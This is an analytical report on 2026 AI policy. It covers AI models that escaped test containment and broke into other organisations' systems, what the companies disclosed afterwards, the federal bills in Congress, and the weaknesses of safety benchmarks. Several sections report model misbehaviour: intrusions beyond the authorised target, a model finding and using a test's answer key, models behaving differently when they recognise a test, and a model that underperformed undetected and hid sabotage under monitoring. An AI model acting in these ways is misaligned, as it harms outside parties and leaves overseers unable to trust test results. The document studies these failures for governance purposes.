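The evidence is strongest for the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim investigated it separately. Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system carried out the intrusion "end to end", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). OpenAI also worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. The evaluator METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

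The public relies much more on OpenAI for what its staff knew and when. OpenAI itself disclosed the missed warnings in May, and that part of its account is more credible because it was embarrassing to admit. But admitting some failures doesn't show that the company has found or disclosed all of them. California alleges that even its subpoenas got little information from the company.

Before Anthropic published its account of its first three incidents, it reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The number of incidents, the models' reasoning and the results of the searches come from Anthropic's own records. The company later gave METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. Anthropic set an initial term of eight weeks for METR's investigation, which Anthropic and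 METR can agree to extend. METR could use this access to check whether Anthropic searched thoroughly and described the known cases fairly.

### Does disclosure show good practice?

OpenAI and Anthropic presented their reports as a service to the industry. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other laboratories to review their own tests. It also listed its voluntary search for incidents among the reasons for "cautious optimism" that companies could overcome this type of risk.

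Anthropic's disclosure is fairly strong evidence of candour, because two of the organisations it contacted had noticed nothing and it could perhaps have kept quiet. OpenAI's is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. OpenAI also released details piecemeal, as Fortune (2026) reported, and did not describe the missed warnings until August. Still, a company that waited until it understood everything would leave other defenders without useful information for weeks.

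Candour about a failure is not evidence that a company is good at preventing failures. The number of incidents a company reports depends on how many occur, what share it detects and what share of those it discloses:

reported incidents = incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose one company has 20 incidents, detects half and discloses all of those, so it reports 10. Another has 100, detects a tenth and discloses half of those, so it reports 5. The second company looks safer although it had five times as many incidents. Regulators who punish companies for the number of incidents they report may therefore discourage them from looking for incidents.

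Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows of these failures only because companies chose to reveal them. This fits Anthropic's incidents well but isn't quite right for Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. Freedman and Hadfield favour a bill in Congress that would license outside verifiers, an approach that Freedman's organisation promotes.

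Disclosures would be better evidence if companies reported how many tests they had searched, how well the search detected known cases and how long each case had gone unnoticed. Anthropic published the number of tests and some information on how long cases had gone unnoticed. An outside team could measure how well the search detects cases by planting simulated break-ins among real transcripts and counting how many it finds.

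### What the companies changed

After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the research model mainly responsible, delayed some training and restricted its test environments' access to the internet. These changes were evidently not enough. In September a research model again gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

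OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but that would help only if someone gave the order in time. In July, OpenAI's models had been running code on Hugging Face's servers for eight days before the company's alert prompted an investigation.

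OpenAI also introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. A safety case should make it easier to find a bad assumption, such as the belief that a service for installing software gave models no route to the internet. But if only OpenAI's staff see the argument and evidence, outsiders must still take the company's word that the assumptions hold.

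Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review found signs of internet access. By the end of August it had tightened containment and monitoring, written new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers mainly onto security work. It then lifted its pause on outside hacking tests of unreleased models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

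Anthropic had also revised its diagnosis of its incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In August it blamed operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The change matters because closing an internet connection fixes only the security problem. A model with the other two faults could do similar damage in ordinary use, where it often needs the internet to do its job.

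As part of the settlement over Fable 5, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. But it released Fable 5.1 in September without letting the UK institute test it first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute could still examine the model after release, but any weakness it found would be in a product already on sale.

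## Congress: federal testing and the override of state law

During the Fable 5 dispute, no federal statute specified who should test frontier models or what evidence would justify stopping one. Members of Congress have since proposed several such statutes. Until late 2026, the leading proposals would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### What companies gain from preemption

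A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which makes the federal rule the most a company has to do. A ceiling would therefore override a stricter state audit requirement. It is a small concession if the federal rule is as strict as the state laws it replaces, and a very large one if there is no federal rule. Either way, companies get one set of definitions and deadlines for the whole country.

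The first attempts to override state AI laws offered nothing in their place. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. By November Republicans were promoting similar language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December the White House issued an executive order against state AI regulation. In spring 2026, Trump officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

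The administration had justified light regulation partly by playing down the danger. Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and David Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". Calling a danger exaggerated is itself a safety claim, and they offered no tests to support it. By May 2026 the White House was worried enough about Claude Mythos Preview to oppose Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120.

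Companies also pointed to what they were already doing, as OpenAI did in its 2025 letter to Newsom. The recognition OpenAI sought would have had some of the effect of preemption without an act of Congress.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal duties in exchange for a three-year override of state laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the override to the catastrophic risks that their bill regulated. States would have kept their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

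Obernolte said the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give developers "clear rules of the road" and keep the United States in the lead (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*), but neither reason depends on the models being safe.

A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, while creating a duty of care for AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that by early December none of the three main bills before Congress would override stronger state laws. If any of these bills passed in its current form, California's proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies would therefore probably survive.

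### Federal testing by agreement

For now, federal testing depends on agreements with companies. The Biden administration had ordered companies to test powerful models and share the results with the government before release, but President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

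CAISI has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Hatheway notes that CAISI concentrates on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. A chatbot's effect on a distressed teenager is well outside that focus. An executive order in June sought voluntary reviews of the top models, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

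The public sees little of the results. Under its old name, CAISI published joint reports with its British counterpart on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, so publication is possible. But in the Fable 5 dispute, the public had only second-hand accounts of what CAISI found.

The arrangement may also no longer be fully voluntary. Hashim and colleagues write that requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. After the Fable 5 order, a company that refuses a review knows the Commerce Department may find another way to stop its model.

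On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate voluntary agreement that has no penalties, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). On 3 December the companies and the White House task force set the agreement's first deadlines. By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January it must adopt standards for its internal controls and set up an independent committee to review whether it is keeping the agreement.

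The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before the standards exist. The accord also did not fully define the "critical areas" that the new controls should monitor, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. None of the four deadlines requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

### Four proposals for a statute

The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. The July bill, H.R. 9925, had three sponsors from each party and went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking. The override may have helped win Republican support for the July bill, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

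Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican. The fourth proposal is a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published on 16 October. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

| Proposal | Who tests, and with what access | Who can block a model, and on what showing | Effect on state law |
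|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July bill | Licensed private verifiers, who can see unredacted records at any time | The commerce secretary, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Independent verifiers | The government, if a model is dangerous | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
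| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The government, by withholding the approval a model needs before release | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or outside use | The commerce secretary, if a model fails federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| Anthropic draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department makes a detailed case that the model poses a risk | Overrides state frontier AI laws and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

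The July FRONTIER bill has the most detailed publication requirements. It would require developers to publish their safety frameworks, a report on each new model and a redacted copy of each annual audit, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

That bill distinguishes two kinds of audit that Illinois's law does not clearly separate. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

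The test for "good enough" is unusual. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) asks whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In its simplest form:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × damage

Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. It would pass if the probability of disaster were below 2%. A more optimistic forecast of the benefits would allow a higher risk, so verifiers would have to check the company's economic claims as carefully as its safety claims. The people exposed to the risk also may not be the ones who benefit.

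The proposals would also benefit companies in different ways. The July bill offered them a single national rule on catastrophic risk and legal protection against arbitrary shutdowns. In return, they would face audits, incident reporting requirements and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The revised bill takes away much of the benefit of a single national rule. MONITOR would require companies to wait for approval of a model, but they could then cite that approval to customers and legislators as an official endorsement.

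The SAFE AI draft is the most demanding. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Companies would have about 18 months to prepare for most of it. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft calls for outside evaluations and has good provisions on security and containment failures. In exchange, the draft would free companies from the state laws and make federal orders much harder to obtain.

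### What happens when the evidence is unclear

Tests often leave it uncertain whether a model is dangerous, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market unless it is approved, whereas Anthropic's draft lets it stay available until someone persuades a judge to stop it.

The July FRONTIER bill falls between them. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the courts.

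The Fable 5 suspension lasted less than three weeks, so a provisional order under the bill could have covered all of it. But the commerce secretary would have had to state the reasons, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and send the order to Congress. Officials published none of this in June. The bill would also have made its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick might still have argued that he could use export controls, since his stated concern was reportedly foreign military intelligence.

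Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court before blocking a model. The judge would have owed no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

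After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic has an obvious reason to want court review, which would make it harder for officials to act without evidence. But if Amazon's jailbreak had unlocked Mythos-level hacking, attackers could have used it while the case was being argued. A short emergency order followed by a hearing deals with both dangers better.

### OpenAI's endorsement of federal audits

On 15 September OpenAI's Chris Lehane endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act at a roundtable with lawmakers. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessments, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, which reported that OpenAI supported "parts of" the bill.

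Endorsing the bill was a smaller concession for OpenAI than it might seem, because the company already faced annual audits in Illinois from 2028, and the federal bill would have replaced that law, along with California's and New York's. The bill would still have required a company of OpenAI's size to get a verifier's judgement on whether its safeguards were adequate, which Illinois doesn't clearly require, and would have exposed it to daily fines. If OpenAI supports the revised bill, which leaves stronger state laws in place, that will be better evidence that it wants the audits for their own sake.

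### A self-regulator for AI companies

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed another route in July 2026, a US-led standards body that would test advanced models before release. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members pay for it, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong. FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA.

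A similar body for AI could hire specialists at industry salaries and update its tests faster than Congress can amend a statute. Companies would have to submit their models to outside testing, but they would gain shared standards and considerable influence over those standards. They could also cite a passing result when arguing against further laws.

But without FINRA's legal backing, such a body might not be able to stop a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen said evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise" without such tools, which include measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks and a duty to fix what the testers find.

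Elon Musk suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and a strong motive to find flaws, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Each company would also have to trust its competitors with unreleased products.

### Objections and replies

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Juan Londono argues that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The argument is stronger for small companies than for the developers these bills cover. If a developer had spent $10 billion on AI over three years, the threshold for the July bill's top tier, and outside reviews cost $20 million a year, three years of reviews would add 0.6% to that spending. The three state frontier laws also overlap heavily, so a company can reuse much of its compliance work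 from one state in the others. But conflicting definitions could still make compliance harder, and the cost would rise if many more states passed their own laws.

In a September letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". It wanted mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government. The coalition also argued that companies' voluntary commitments are inadequate because the companies decide how far those commitments go.

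The coalition wrote that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts made it "clear" that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic and plausibly existential risks. The incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of models that then break into other organisations' computers, but weaker evidence about risks on a much larger scale.

The July FRONTIER bill was stricter than California's SB 53 in several ways. It required audits, set daily fines and counted any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if nobody was hurt, though its definitions didn't cover that term. Attorneys general in states that opted in could have received incident reports and enforced the law. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had criticised the June draft, backed the bill after its override of state law was narrowed, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

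The federal bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its coverage could have weakened over time because the regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fell below it. California's new bill would set a lower threshold, but the federal override would probably have made the state's audit and reporting rules unenforceable.

Anthropic's draft drew harsher criticism on this point because it would have overridden state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. More precise wording could still override the main state laws, so critics can't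 judge the revision until they see the text.

Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait the biggest problem with the SAFE AI draft because models improve so quickly. The commerce secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, which partly answers the objection. The wait may still be needed to hire evaluators and write the standards they will apply. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the July bill established its new regulator in a single line of the definitions but gave it a long list of rules to write.

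Under the FRONTIER Act, developers write their own frameworks and verifiers propose their own methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends this as a way to keep up with the technology without fixing technical standards in law. Under the July bill, the regulator limits the companies' discretion by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and licensing verifiers. Anthropic's draft has no such licensing, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

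Government standards have a different weakness. In May, critics of federal review argued in Platformer that an administration could withhold approval from models whose answers it considered "woke", or use the threat of doing so to extract favours. Anthropic's lawyers might make much the same argument now.

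## Why test results support less than the claims built on them

Each of the main proposals before Congress would have someone judge from test results whether a frontier model is dangerous. This is hard because "this model is safe to release" combines five smaller claims, and published tests usually support only some of them.

### The steps in a release claim

| Step | What has to be true | What developers usually publish |
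|---|---|---|
| Right property | The score tracks the harm named in the claim | A benchmark score, often with little evidence of what the benchmark measures |
| Worst behaviour | Testers came close to the worst the model can do | Red-teaming results, which show only the failures testers managed to find |
| Same version | Customers get what the testers tried | Tests of a sibling model, or of the same model with other settings or safeguards |
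| Real use | The test resembles what users and attackers do | A warning that the rates don't represent ordinary use |
| Acceptable risk | Someone has set a limit, and the remaining risk is below it | A word such as "low", seldom a number |

If any step fails, the conclusion doesn't follow. A regulator who is 90% sure of each step can be only 59% sure of all five, if the doubts are independent. More testing on one step helps little, since raising confidence in that step to 99% raises the total only to 65%. The argument from Doctronic's 99% figure failed at the first step, because the study behind the figure didn't test prescription renewals.

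OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has fairly strong evidence for some steps. OpenAI looked for the worst behaviour using automated attackers that adapted over several turns, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt within a given budget. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which are closer to real work than most benchmarks. Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although this figure is only relative.

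When the tested and released versions differ, what the results support depends on how they differ. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without its production filters, so the finished product should do at least as well. But in an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings, where most use occurs, and capability at the highest, so the safety scores don't cover higher settings. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable, but testing Fable 5 directly would provide better evidence.

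No test can settle how much risk is acceptable. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its hacking tests. A legislator can't learn from either rating how much risk would have stopped the release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" and warns that current methods can give unreliable assessments of how systems behave in the real world (cited in Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, *The Evaluation Differential*, 2026).

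### The safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They used the word "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. A model's capability score c is:

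c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

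| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists known tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
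| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. This is a slightly low standard, because a benchmark tends to correlate more strongly with a combined score than with another single benchmark. The 71% figure implies that a typical capability benchmark correlates at about 84% with the combined score. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close even to this higher figure.

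Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability and training compute. A company could therefore raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. They criticised Google DeepMind for reporting part of BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a safety measure even though scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

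A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever the cause. But the score is poor evidence of any special effort on safety, and the same growth in ability can make other harms worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that GPT-5 may be judged less safe than GPT-2 because it is capable enough to help design a weapon.

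The individual correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. The popular Chatbot Arena ranking has a correlation of 62%, which is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The models are also old now, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### What benchmarks measure

A much larger review examined how researchers build benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a project led from Oxford, began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search, an automated screen and a manual check reduced these to 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts reviewed them and found that:

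- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to
- only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results

"Harmlessness" was one of the contested terms. If two companies define it differently, both can truthfully report a high score even though their models behave quite differently. The percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. Most of the benchmarks tested ability, and the review didn't cover companies' private tests.

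Desai, Truong and colleagues returned to the question in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they analysed. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models differently. Scores on some ethics and bias benchmarks also correlated more closely with ability than with one another, much as the 2024 study had found. The results held for models from before and after October 2024.

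For example, one question in the bias benchmark BBQ states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and its accuracy score would be the same either way. Across the models, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new commercial model.

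How a benchmark was graded also mattered. Benchmarks that used a language model as judge tended to resemble one another, even when their subjects differed. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a company can improve a refusal score just by making its model more cautious.

Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove they are badly made, since safety may consist of several unrelated properties. If so, a good score on one benchmark is still valid evidence, but only about the property it measures.

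Tests of agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a check of 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks, which found little agreement among the benchmarks. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvements in ability would predict, so safety isn't simply a by-product of ability. A developer can therefore show real progress on safety, preferably by comparing models of similar ability with and without a new safety technique.

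### Testing before and after safeguards

A model may give no dangerous help because it lacks the knowledge or because its safeguards hold the knowledge back. If someone defeats the safeguards, the two cases have very different consequences. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore argue for testing both before and after a company adds safeguards. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes four possible results:

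| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the dangerous ability | Probably safe to offer online or even for download | Possibly safe now, but needs better safeguards before a more capable model |
| Has the dangerous ability | Possibly safe online, if the company protects the weights and restricts retraining | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

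Bowen and colleagues illustrated the idea with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. To test the safeguards, they had a language model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe. An automated grader then judged the replies.

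OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%, a difference that a test of knowledge alone would have missed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but answered fewer questions correctly (55% and 45%). Testing only refusals would not have shown that o1 could do more harm than these two if someone got past its safeguards.

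If the limits were 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before release. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work by Bowen and colleagues, calls these limits arbitrary and says the exercise was not a formal safety evaluation. The sample of 39 requests is also small. If a model complied with five of them (13%), the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true rate would be about 6% to 27%, so even the better models might exceed the 20% limit.

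Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous abilities using versions that rarely refused, while Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Outside evaluators mostly tested finished products, perhaps because companies gave them access to nothing else.

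One objection is that a company needs only one good argument that its model is safe. If the model can't help to make a chemical weapon, its refusals hardly matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing the refusals still shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. The reverse argument, that a model's capabilities hardly matter if it refuses to help, is weaker because it fails once someone finds a way past the refusals, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

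Testing a model without its safeguards still doesn't reveal its full ability. Better instructions or tools may bring out more than the testers saw, so the result is a minimum estimate of that ability.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. The score no longer measured only research skill.

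Vishwarupe and colleagues collected figures on how often models recognize that they are being tested. According to its system card, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. Anthropic's researchers also looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. They found them in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. These figures suggest that models don't always say when they recognize a test. But they come from different tests, so the gap between 9% and 26% doesn't measure how much recognition goes unspoken.

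The problem affects one of OpenAI's most striking results for GPT-6 Astra. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0%. But Transformer reported that references to being evaluated appeared much more often in Astra's written reasoning than in Sol's. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

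Astra may be better behaved, or it may only behave better when it recognises a test. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the difference that matters as:

difference = rate in tests − rate in real use

In one hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and a company claims that the rate in real use is below 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use than in tests, the true rate is 25% and the claim is false. An average test score can't show this difference, because a model that behaves perfectly in tests and badly elsewhere can have the same overall average as one that behaves moderately well everywhere.

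A model's ability to detect tests weakens some claims more than others. If a model writes a working cyberattack in a test, it can write one, whether or not it detected the test. A claim about how often it does so is weaker, and a claim that it never does so is weaker still if the model could suppress the behaviour when it detects a test.

The more tests the model recognises as tests, the less its results show. Suppose it passes 300 independent tests but would misbehave only when it didn't recognise that it was being tested. If it recognised a quarter of the tests, the other 225 would still be informative, and the 3/n bound would rise only from 1% to about 1.3%. If it recognised 95%, only 15 would be informative, and the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 18%.

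However, a model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour. *SayDo* (November 2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. In one episode, a model reasoned that the correct answer might be to refuse, but still poured the liquid as instructed.

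*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes similarly mixed results. In one experiment, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, such changes had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers.

Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that auditors run the same tasks in settings that resemble tests and settings that resemble real use, then limit the safety claim to what the comparison supports. This would help, but a model may recognise that the realistic setting is also a test. Checking the model's written reasoning only partly solves this, because OpenAI warns that reasoning about oversight may stop appearing there as training continues.

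### Can tests rule out hidden aims?

A hidden aim is even harder to rule out than a dangerous ability, because a model with such an aim might have a reason to pass the test. If the model conceals its aim during testing, its test record will be the same as that of a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of observed behaviour can prove that a model has no hidden aim.

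Bayes' rule shows when this argument works:

odds of a hidden aim after testing = odds before × (chance of a clean record with the aim ÷ chance without it)

If a hidden aim never shows in tests, a model that has it is as likely to pass as one that doesn't, so passing is no evidence either way. But if the aim would show in 1% of runs, a model that had it would pass 300 independent runs only about 5% of the time. A clean record would therefore divide the odds that the model has the aim by about 20. Seth and Sankarapu are right that behaviour can't prove a hidden aim is absent, but it can be good evidence against an aim that would sometimes show.

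The Astra system card gives some reason to worry about concealment. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. These results show what the model can do when instructed, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do unprompted.

Seth and Sankarapu also reviewed 21 governance instruments, 17 of them laws, codes or guidelines issued after 2019 in 13 jurisdictions. They compared the access each instrument's evidence seems to require with the access outside reviewers usually get. None matched on every claim. Singapore's AI Verify came closest because it mostly concerns properties that ordinary tests can measure, such as robustness and demographic bias.

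The review is useful, but some of its judgements are doubtful. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. California's SB 53 was one of the four, yet they say it has no civil penalties when it does allow fines. They also interpret SB 53 as assuming that developers can show a model has no hidden objectives. The law requires companies to assess and disclose catastrophic risks, and companies can do that while admitting they can't rule out hidden objectives. The gap is therefore clearest when a company or official treats these disclosures as proof.

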